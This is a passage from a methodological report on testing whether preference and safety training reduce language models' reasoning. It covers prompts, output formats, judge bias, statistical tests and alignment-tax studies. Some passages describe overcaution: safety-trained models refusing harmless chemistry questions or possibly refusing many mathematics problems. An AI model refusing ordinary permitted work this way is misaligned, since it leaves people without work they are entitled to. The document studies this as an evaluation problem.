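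A starting score that is too low can also hide a loss. Suppose a base model can solve 64% of problems but scores 49% because of a bad prompt. If training lowers its true success rate to 60% but teaches it the expected format, its score will rise by 11 points. Claims that post-training improves reasoning therefore need as much scrutiny as claims that post-training weakens it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in a talk after their reply on GPT-4, listed sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models. Testers should send both versions of a model the same prompt if they want to measure default behaviour, but tune the prompt and sampling settings separately for each version if they want to measure ability. When tuning, they should try the same number of prompts with each version, choose the one that works best on practice problems, and use new problems for the main test.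 A drop that appears only with the shared prompt is a change in default behaviour.

### What forced formats do to reasoning

Software that uses a model's answers often requires a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each part of the answer in a labelled field. Tam and colleagues reported that such requirements make models reason worse but help them classify items. If that is right, a test that requires JSON could show a difference between versions that would not appear if the models answered in ordinary text.

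Kurt, who works for a company that makes software for structured output, replied that Tam and colleagues had used much worse prompts for the JSON tests. One included the instruction to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the last-letter task when the software enforced JSON and 73% when it didn't. The difference is about six questions out of 150, so the result shows no obvious harm from JSON but doesn't show that JSON helped.

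Kurt's results did not hold for every model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced them for Llama and then repeated the tests with GPT-4o-mini. JSON made little difference on two of the three tasks. The third task, tracking objects as people swap them, is the most relevant to reasoning depth because it has the clearest chain of dependent steps. GPT-4o-mini scored 95% on it in ordinary text and 90% in enforced JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in text and 66% in JSON.

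*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports a much larger test, with ten models and four formats. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by between 1 and 7 points even when software didn't enforce the format. Three newer closed models lost almost none. The researchers at first measured a larger loss in mathematics, but part of it came from extraction rules that missed right answers inside the formatting, so they switched to a model that compared answers by meaning. The results of any format test therefore also depend on how well the extraction program works.

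Formatting instructions also changed how much the models wrote. Among open models, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the same model's ordinary answers, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Asking for an ordinary answer first and reformatting it in a second request recovered most of the lost accuracy. Letting a model reason before it began the formatted answer also worked on most reasoning tasks.

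One of their results shows that enforcing a format can badly mislead someone comparing versions. In ordinary text, GPT-5-nano scored 88.2% on the mathematics test and the newer GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9%. When OpenAI's software enforced an XML format, the older model scored 86.7% and the newer one 29.5% with the same prompt. The newer model had filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. When the prompt requested XML but the software didn't enforce it, GPT-5.4-nano lost less than 3 points. If a company's software enforced XML, the model's reasoning would have appeared to collapse after the upgrade, although it could still do the mathematics.

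Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tried to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of a long prompt. One prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Another asked for the same details as the JSON prompt, such as the known values and a check of each step, but in ordinary prose. The problems were 100 of the hardest in a standard collection of competition mathematics.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
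|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's loss came largely from answers that hit the token limit, so it belongs with the problem of unequal budgets. GPT-4o-mini lost just as much with four times the budget and no cut-off answers, so the token limit does not explain its loss. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5, but their JSON format had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. The size of the loss evidently depends on how much the format requires the model to write.

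Fan argues that formats hurt only models with little spare capacity for the task. This is hard to test because Sonnet and Haiku did equally well with the simple prompt, so those scores don't show which had more spare capacity. Fan also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, but that is a net loss of only seven problems out of 133. Fan cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that some formats hurt some models, but not a general rule that JSON harms reasoning.

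The largest loss came when Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which passes values straight to other software. The model scored 10% instead of 60% because it wrote only the values and no reasoning, so it had to solve each problem almost at once. In tests of depth, both versions should reason in ordinary text before they give a formatted answer. If a product requires a stricter format, testers should measure the format's effect separately.

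### How length and style influence judges

For essays, advice and other open-ended requests, testers usually ask people or another model which of two answers is better. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that model judges can favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and their own text. Lists can make a thin argument look well organised, and a confident tone can make a wrong answer sound reliable. A version trained to write briefly and admit uncertainty could therefore lose these comparisons even if its reasoning had improved.

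Putting the answers in random order deals with position. Length and visible formatting require a statistical correction, and leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have published ratings with one. The usual starting point is a model in which each version has a strength s, and the probability P that a judge prefers A to B depends on the difference in strength. The correction adds a term for length:

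ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B) + γ × d.

Here d is the difference in length, measured in doublings, and γ is how much one doubling influences the judge. A regression estimates the strengths and γ together from many votes. Setting d to zero then gives the predicted preference at equal length. Style-controlled ratings add similar terms for the number of headings, list items and bold phrases.

Suppose judges prefer an old version's answers 60% of the time, and those answers are twice as long as the new version's. The left side of the equation is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If γ is 0.5, the difference in strength is 0.41 − 0.5, or −0.09, which means that judges would prefer the old version's answers about 48% of the time if both versions' answers were the same length.

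The regression can estimate γ only if the difference in length varies. If the old version's answers are always exactly twice as long, more data from those two versions can't separate the old version's strength from the effect of length. Tone is even harder to control for, because there is no obvious way to measure how confident an answer sounds. Testers can have a third model rewrite both answers in the same plain style, but they then need to check that the rewriting hasn't repaired or damaged the reasoning.

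Controlling for length can also remove the effect a tester is looking for. If a new version writes less because it skips steps that the problem needs, judges may rightly prefer the old one, and the regression will attribute some of that preference to length. Length-controlled ratings are useful for finding out whether users like a version for more than its wordiness, but they are a poor test of whether training for brevity cuts needed steps.

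A more direct way to control for formatting is to remove it. Lee and colleagues found that asking models for documents in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, lowered the scores a model judge gave their writing. They then removed the markup and had the judge score the plain prose. GPT-5-nano's score still dropped by 4.0 points, compared with 4.8 with the markup, so most of the drop came from the writing itself.

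### When perceived depth depends on the judge

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (September 2026) compared human judges with model judges. "Psychological depth" here means qualities such as authenticity, empathy and emotional effect, not the depth of a chain of reasoning. Reasoning models and models without long reasoning wrote short stories from the same 20 premises. The study paired GPT-5, at two effort settings, with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which made 60 pairs of stories. Seven students chose between paired stories without knowing which model had written them, and a panel of language models scored each story.

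The model judges gave the reasoning model's story the higher overall score in 59 of the 60 pairs. The readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60% to 63% of their votes, but chose DeepSeek-R1 over V3 in only 43%. The judges gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences and less varied vocabulary, both more common in the reasoning models' stories. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the judges were responding at least partly to style.

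The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because a judge that detects a small but consistent difference will choose the same side almost every time, while people who barely notice the difference will split their votes. The readers also agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so there was no clear human preference for the judges to match. Even so, the judges favoured DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, although the readers leaned slightly the other way.

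The researchers had chosen these judges because their scores matched human ratings fairly well on an older set of stories, with a correlation of 0.65. All five judge configurations also favoured the reasoning models, so comparing the judges with each other did not reveal the problem. Before testers rely on a model judge to compare two versions, they should have people compare a sample of answers from both, even if the judge has a good record on older models' writing.

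## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

A model's score usually varies slightly when it is run on the same test twice, so a small gap between two versions may be due to chance. Suppose an old version solves 350 of 500 problems (70%) and a new version solves 330 (66%), with equal budgets and reliable marking. The strength of the evidence that the new version is worse depends on how often the two versions disagreed on individual problems, which the scores don't show.

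### Comparing versions problem by problem

The simplest test treats the scores as if they came from two separate sets of problems. The standard error, or typical chance error, of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.05 points for the old version and 2.12 for the new one. The standard error of their difference is √(2.05² + 2.12²), or 2.95 points. Dividing the 4-point fall by 2.95 gives z = 1.4. By convention, a difference is significant if z exceeds 1.96, because two equally good versions would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. They would produce a z of 1.4 or more about 17% of the time, so this test gives no clear evidence of a decline.

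But the two versions answered the same problems:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 310 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 130 |

On 440 problems the versions got the same mark, which gives no information about which is better. If they were equally good, each of the other 60 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b problems that only the old version solved and c that only the new one solved,

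χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67.

The square root of this is z = 2.6, and two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.0 to 7.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever possible because they require no extra data. The same problems tend to be hard for different models, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison.

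Testers can also calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 1.3% here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the ordinary test or a slightly adjusted "mid-p" version because the exact test is too cautious. The ordinary and mid-p tests both give 1.0% here. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided test, which looks only for declines and halves the p-value. This is legitimate if the testers chose it before seeing which version did better.

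### Where the variation comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the testers happened to choose these questions and not others of the same kind. The variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured prediction noise by running nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices a model makes while writing. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. They write that scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but their table for this test has none above 8.9. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, which it reaches when the model has a 50% chance of getting each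 question right. The figure of 15 is probably the range between the best and worst runs.

Even the smaller figures are large enough to invalidate many published comparisons. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so two single runs of it would differ by at least 10 points (three questions) about one time in five. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for three models built from this one. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds, those models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with no significant gain over the original.

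Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise from 4.8 points to 1.5 but doesn't reduce the data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A single score of 28.7% on 30 questions has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Since variances add, the data noise is √(8.3² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points. Only more questions or a paired comparison can reduce it.

Hardware and software add more variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 when they ran the same model on five computer clusters. Five averages of ten seeds each would spread over about 4 or 5 points by chance, so the hardware may explain only part of this. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence. Its experiments turned off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, and varied only the type and number of processors and how many questions ran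 at once. One reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points across twelve set-ups, and its output length for the same question varied by about 9,200 tokens.

Rounding can make the same model produce different reasoning traces on different hardware. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one example, the two most likely next words had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. A rounding difference can swap their order, and the traces then diverge. The variation on AIME disappeared when Yuan and colleagues ran the calculations at higher precision. Testers with open weights should run both versions on the same set-up. Users of a closed product can't control the hardware, but they can alternate requests between the two versions over the same days.

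A model's answers can change between runs without its accuracy declining, so a test for decline should compare how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical run of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 problems, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on a retest, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of them both times.

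In tests that use a model as a judge, the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt also add error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring this error made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in his applications. Adding test problems makes the understatement worse, because it narrows the confidence interval without reducing the error from the judge and prompt.

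### Repeated answers and related problems

If each version answers every problem several times, McNemar's table no longer works, because a version may get the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each problem, testers should calculate the old version's share of correct answers minus the new version's. The average of these differences is the measured fall in accuracy, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of problems. Ten answers to each of 30 problems therefore still gives n = 30.

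Averaging can help a lot when prediction noise dominates, which Wang finds is typical in paired comparisons. One of his examples compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on a 500-problem coding test. With one answer per problem, the paired difference had a z-score of 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Related questions make a test less informative than its size suggests. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. The same issue affects depth tests if they reuse one logic program for many questions or reword each problem several times.

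A version of McNemar's test for related pairs, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses to compare patients' answers with their relatives', handles this. With groups of equal size, let g be the number of problems in a group that only the old version solved, minus the number that only the new one solved. Then

χ² = (sum of g)² / (sum of g²).

If every problem is its own group, this is the ordinary test. Suppose the 500 problems in the example are instead 100 templates with five variants each, and the versions disagree on either all five variants of a template or none. The 40 losses then come from eight templates and the 20 gains from four, so the 60 disagreements provide only as much evidence as 12 independent ones. The sum of g is still 20, but the sum of g² is 12 × 25 = 300, so χ² is 1.33 and z is 1.15.

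### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point fall. The measured fall must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. It will do so 80% of the time if the true fall is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With a variance v per problem, the standard error is √(v/n), so

δ = 2.8 × √(v/n), and therefore n = 7.85 × v / δ².

In a paired test with one answer per problem, v is almost exactly the share of problems on which the versions disagree, which was 12% in the example. With δ = 0.02, n is about 2,350. Other designs need different numbers:

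| Design | Variance per problem | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems for each version | 0.43 | 8,400 per version |
| Same problems, Wang's rule of thumb | 0.21 | 4,100 |
| Same problems, 12% disagreement | 0.12 | 2,350 |
| As above, three answers per problem | 0.06 | 1,180 |

Wang's rule is that the paired variance is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. It's useful before a pilot, although answers from neighbouring versions may differ less than it predicts. The last row is for the case where three-quarters of the variance is prediction noise. Repeating each problem then halves the number of problems needed but requires 3,540 answers from each version instead of 2,350. If a generator can supply new problems, adding them therefore requires fewer answers than repeating old ones.

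Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. He mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives a variance of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. His example also assumes no prediction noise, which is unrealistic for models that write out their reasoning, so the true requirement is usually higher than either figure.

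With only 500 problems and 12% disagreement, the chance of detecting a true 2-point fall is about one in four. A measured fall would have to reach 3 points to be significant, so any significant fall would be at least 50% larger than the true one.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by leaving out problems whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the model and two compressed versions of it. For tests of the flattening claim, it is safer to remove only the problems that the old and new versions both always fail, because a real loss would be clearest on problems the old version always solved.

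### Testing whether the loss grows with depth

A significant fall in the total score may come from a loss of depth or from answers spoiled at every depth. Testing on problems with different numbers of steps makes the two easy to tell apart. In this example, the old version has a per-step success rate of 0.98. One new version has the same rate but spoils 10% of its answers. Another spoils none, but its per-step rate is 0.97, which shortens its depth horizon.

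| Required depth | Old version | New version, spoils 10% | New version, lower per-step rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| 20 | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| 40 | 45% | 40% | 30% |

The version that spoils answers scores nine-tenths of the old version's rate at every depth. For the version with the lower per-step rate, the ratio falls from 0.95 at depth 5 to 0.66 at depth 40. The formula c × p^N from earlier explains why. Taking logarithms gives

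ln P = ln c + N × ln p,

which is a straight line in N. A general fall lowers the whole line, and a loss of depth makes it steeper. Statisticians call this change in slope a version-by-depth interaction. With two depths, the test compares the logarithms of the two ratios. In the last column they differ by 0.36. With 200 problems at each depth, the standard error is about 0.14 even without pairing, so z is 2.6.

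When a test covers many depths, testers can fit one regression to all the answers, with terms for version, depth and their product. The regression should also include a random term for each problem's difficulty. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether differences between search models depend on query type.

An interaction between version and depth can appear or disappear depending on the scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* warns psychologists about the same problem. Logistic regression, the standard method for right-or-wrong answers, uses the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)). On that scale, the gap between the old version and the new version that spoils 10% of its answers shrinks from 0.77 at depth 5 to 0.18 at depth 40. The new version would therefore seem to handle depth better, although the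 per-step rates are identical. It is better to use ln P or fit c × p^N directly, and to publish the raw success rate at every depth. If the new version is better on shallow problems and worse on deep ones, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

### Comparing versions that took different tests

Sometimes the developer has already withdrawn the old version, and only its results on an older set of problems survive. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to compare results on different sets. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each version an ability θ and each problem a difficulty d:

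ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − d.

Problems that appear in both sets, known as anchor items, link the two scales. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* describes the same design in large school surveys such as PISA. Suppose the old version solved 70% of one set of 500 problems and the new version solved 60% of another. If 100 problems are in both sets, and the old version solved 62 of them and the new one 65, the second set is evidently harder and the new version may be slightly better. If nobody has tested other models, this comparison is only as precise as a 100-problem test. The remaining 800 problems don't help because only one version attempted each of them, so a wrong answer could equally mean a weak version or a hard problem.

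Results from other models can supply the missing difficulties. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their method assumes that a single number captures a model's ability, which they admit isn't true. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A version that gained knowledge but lost depth could move up the scale, so a general index like this is a poor test of the flattening claim.

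Linking also assumes that a problem is equally hard for all model versions of equal ability. Psychometricians call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests for it by comparing groups of models after matching them on ability. Any remaining difference in performance on a problem suggests that the problem partly measures something other than that ability.

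*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a model got a question right often depended on which answer was correct. On a set of logic questions, BgGPT got all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" right and all 128 whose answer was "no" wrong. Another model did the reverse. Their scores were 49% and 51%, but changing the proportion of "yes" and "no" questions could put either model far ahead. GPT-4's apparent collapse on prime numbers had the same cause.

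Statistical corrections for such biases are risky. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers were correct, then removed that part. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from a different scoring method, and the correction lowered it to 0.88. It's safer to balance the answers when building the test.

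Robust linking, a common remedy, could hide a loss of depth. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* compares methods for measuring change between two test dates, including robust linking, which gives less weight to shared items whose relative difficulty has changed. If a new version has lost depth, the deep problems will have become harder for it relative to the shallow ones, so robust linking may give less weight to the problems that reveal the loss. Testers should link the scales using only shallow problems, then examine the deep ones separately.

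### Searching many benchmarks for one decline

When someone compares two equally good versions on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Reporting only a benchmark that gave a false alarm would make it look as if the model had declined. Trying several prompts, effort settings or extraction rules and keeping the worst result has the same effect. A developer can just as easily search for a benchmark that shows no decline.

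Holm's method corrects for making many comparisons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest of 20 to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The 1% result from the 500-problem example wouldn't pass if it were the best of 20. The correction has to include every comparison the testers ran, and the software package *evalci* (2026) applies it to all of them, not just the ones a user might want to report.

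Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks into one decision in three ways. The first pools all the disagreements, which works best when a decline affects many tasks. The second tests whether the largest fall on any benchmark is bigger than chance would explain, given the number of benchmarks, which suits a decline on one task. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values and falls between the two. They raise an alarm if any of the three resulting p-values is below 0.05, which can nearly triple the false-alarm rate. They report in their abstract that the method can confidently detect a fall of only 0.3 points, but the smallest of the three p-values for that fall was 0.025. Multiplying it by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.075, which is not significant. Their evidence for a 0.8-point fall in a smaller model is much stronger, with a pooled p-value of 0.00002.

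The best protection is to write down the plan before running the main test. For a test of the flattening claim, it should specify:

- the exact versions, with dates or identifiers, and the hardware or service that will run them
- the prompts, effort settings, token caps and number of answers per problem
- the extraction rule, and how unreadable or unfinished answers count
- the depths, the number of problems at each and how related problems are grouped
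- the main comparison, its scale, whether it is one-sided and the smallest difference that matters

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* gives a good example of separating planned comparisons from exploratory ones. It reports 28 comparisons that were fixed in writing before the main runs and labels the other 12 exploratory. It applies Holm's method both to the planned tests and to all 40. Exploratory results can still be useful, but testers should confirm them on new problems.

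*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two checks that would suit tests of reasoning depth. One compares two sets of answers from the same model version, so any measured decline must be a false alarm. The other makes a change with a known effect, such as running the old version at lower effort, to confirm that the test can detect a real loss.

To support a claim that nothing has changed, researchers also need to define the smallest difference that matters, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. If they set it at a 2-point fall, a confidence interval from a 1.5-point fall to a 1-point gain rules out a meaningful decline. An interval from a 5-point fall to a 1-point gain doesn't, although neither result is significant.

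## Testing whether preference and safety training reduce reasoning

A sound comparison can show that a newer version reasons worse than an older one, but showing that preference or safety training caused the decline requires two versions that differ only in that training. Early studies of large models found small or mixed effects. The most alarming recent results come from training on a thousand safety examples alone, and from a test with only three logic questions.

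### A design that can show cause

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and a finished chat model, which researchers can compare. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, does this with Meta's models and explains why the comparison can't isolate one cause. Meta's post-training combines preference training with instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on answer formats, and Meta doesn't release the intermediate checkpoints. Base models also follow chat templates unreliably, so the researchers had to use a different test format than in their main experiments.

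It is better to take one checkpoint, apply a single stage of training, and test the model before and after. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance between those two points and attributes all of it to safety training. But further training of any kind can disturb abilities that it doesn't exercise. Testers therefore need a control, which is a second copy of the starting checkpoint trained on neutral data for the same number of updates and at the same learning rate. The drop then splits into two parts:

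before − after safety = (before − after neutral) + (after neutral − after safety).

Suppose the starting checkpoint solves 60% of fifteen-step problems, the safety-trained copy 52% and the control 54%. The safety tax as *SAVeR²* defines it is 8 points, but the control lost 6 points without training on any safety data. The content of the safety data therefore accounts for only the other 2 points.

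The neutral data should resemble the safety data in everything except topic. If every safety example has a one-line reasoning trace, the control model should train on easy, harmless questions that also have one-line traces. Otherwise the experiment can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of learning to write briefly.

Testers can get further evidence by training copies of the model on different numbers of examples, say 250, 500 and 1,000. If reasoning declines with more safety training but not with more neutral training, the decline is hard to explain unless safety training caused it. Each training size needs several runs, because runs with identical settings can produce models of different ability. Testers should then give every copy the same problems at a range of depths, with the same prompts and token budgets, so that they can compare the copies problem by problem.

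### Forgetting, refusals and changes of style

Safety training could lower a reasoning score in at least three ways. One is forgetting, where training on refusals changes weights that the model also uses for algebra, and the refusal examples don't correct changes that make its algebra worse. If this happens, the depth horizon stays short even when the prompt asks for every step and allows a long answer.

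A model may also start to refuse harmless problems, such as a chemistry question that mentions a poison. If it refuses equally often at every depth, the refusals, like the spoiled answers in the earlier example, don't make the decline with depth steeper. Testers should count refusals separately and by subject, since they may be concentrated in chemistry and biology.

A change in writing style is easy to mistake for forgetting, because both lower accuracy most on problems that take many steps. But if the model has only learned to write too briefly, it should recover most of the lost accuracy when it is asked to write out every step and is compared, at equal length, with a copy that didn't get the training.

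### The alignment tax in early models

Researchers were concerned about an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by alignment training, before ChatGPT was released. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest interventions to make models helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did find losses in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. They trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people, then used reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that people preferred. They published scores for each stage, so readers can separate the effect of preference training from that of imitation.

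The table shows results for their largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. DROP and SQuADv2 are both reading tests. DROP questions often involve counting or adding things mentioned in a passage, while SQuADv2 questions are about facts from a passage. In RTE, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Stage | DROP, no examples in prompt | DROP, with examples | SQuADv2, with examples | RTE, with examples |
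|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| After imitation | 15.8 | 35.9 | 65.9 | 70.0 |
| After preference training | 13.1 | 27.8 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| Preference training with pretraining data mixed in | 15.2 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 76.5 |

Imitation training seems to have lowered the model's DROP score by 12 points when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, the loss disappears, so the model could still do the task. A change of style is a likely explanation, because the DROP score depends on how closely an answer's wording matches the reference, and a chatty reply matches poorly. Preference training, by contrast, lowered the DROP score by 8 points and the SQuADv2 score by 14 even with examples in the prompt, although the RTE score rose slightly.

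Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by mixing in pretraining data, so that the model still trained on predicting ordinary text while it learned human preferences. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much less well. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover even at 100 times the usual penalty. The amount of training also mattered. When they trained that model for twice as long, with pretraining data mixed in, its scores on the two tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

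Among early published results, these come closest to comparing individual training stages. But Ouyang and colleagues did not vary the reasoning depth their tasks required, and they prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness during training, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effects of safety training.

Anthropic trained its models for harmlessness, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect on performance depended on model size. Small models did much worse after training, a loss the paper calls a severe "alignment tax". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after training when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. This suggests that training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, since examples in the prompt have the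 same effect. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage, none of which needs a long chain of steps. In a separate experiment, the same kind of training improved the programming of models that had already specialised in code.

Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The warning is fair, but the InstructGPT results show that larger models don't always lose less from preference training. With examples in the prompt, models given preference training without pretraining data scored lower on SQuADv2 than GPT-3 models of the same size, by 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 18 points at 175 billion. The two companies used different data and methods, and either could matter more than size.

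OpenAI made a cruder check on GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the model after preference training on the multiple-choice parts of various exams. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%. Individual exams moved by much more, in both directions:

| Exam | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
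| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |

Most of these changes could be due to chance. The GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question exam, on which the gain would be four questions. OpenAI left out questions that need a written answer because the trained model's skill at following instructions would have given it an advantage. That was reasonable, but a loss of depth would be easiest to see on those questions. The comparison is good evidence that preference training did not erase much of GPT-4's knowledge, but weak evidence about its effect on long reasoning.

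### Safety training after reasoning training

The question arises again with reasoning models, because training a model to reason can undo its earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) studied s1.1-32B, made by training Alibaba's Qwen 32B Instruct to imitate long reasoning traces. It gave harmful answers to 60% of 1,000 harmful prompts, compared with 17% for the original Qwen model. The researchers then trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples in five passes.

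The experiment used two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, every trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the traces are long and specific to the request.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
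| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal cut average accuracy by 31 points, far too much to be chance, and left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain cut it by 7 points. That effect is less certain because the drop on AIME is three questions out of 30, but the drop on MATH500 is just large enough to be statistically significant by itself.

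Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable. Their results for a second model, LIMO-32B, fit this poorly. Training it on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model got no safer, its loss of accuracy can't have been a trade for safety. It looks more like damage from training on unfamiliar text. A third model, which learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain. The SafeChain traces came from a close relative of that model, and the researchers suggest that familiar data may do less harm. A control trained on neutral traces from the same source would test this directly, but they did not include one.

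The experiment also can't show whether the DirectRefusal model had lost the ability to reason. It was trained on the same six-word trace 5,000 times, so it may have stopped reasoning early or refused mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues report neither refusals nor output lengths on the three benchmarks. The model kept about half its score on MATH500 and a third on the harder AIME, and a loss of reasoning depth would also cause a larger drop on the harder benchmark. But the AIME score is based on four correct answers, so the results are equally consistent with the model refusing nearly half of all problems.

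One of the paper's examples suggests that SafeChain also shortened traces. When asked to translate a swear word into Spanish, the original model wrote about 900 words of reasoning and found the word, while the SafeChain model wrote about half as many and didn't find it. Rerunning the benchmarks with an instruction to write out every step would have been more useful.

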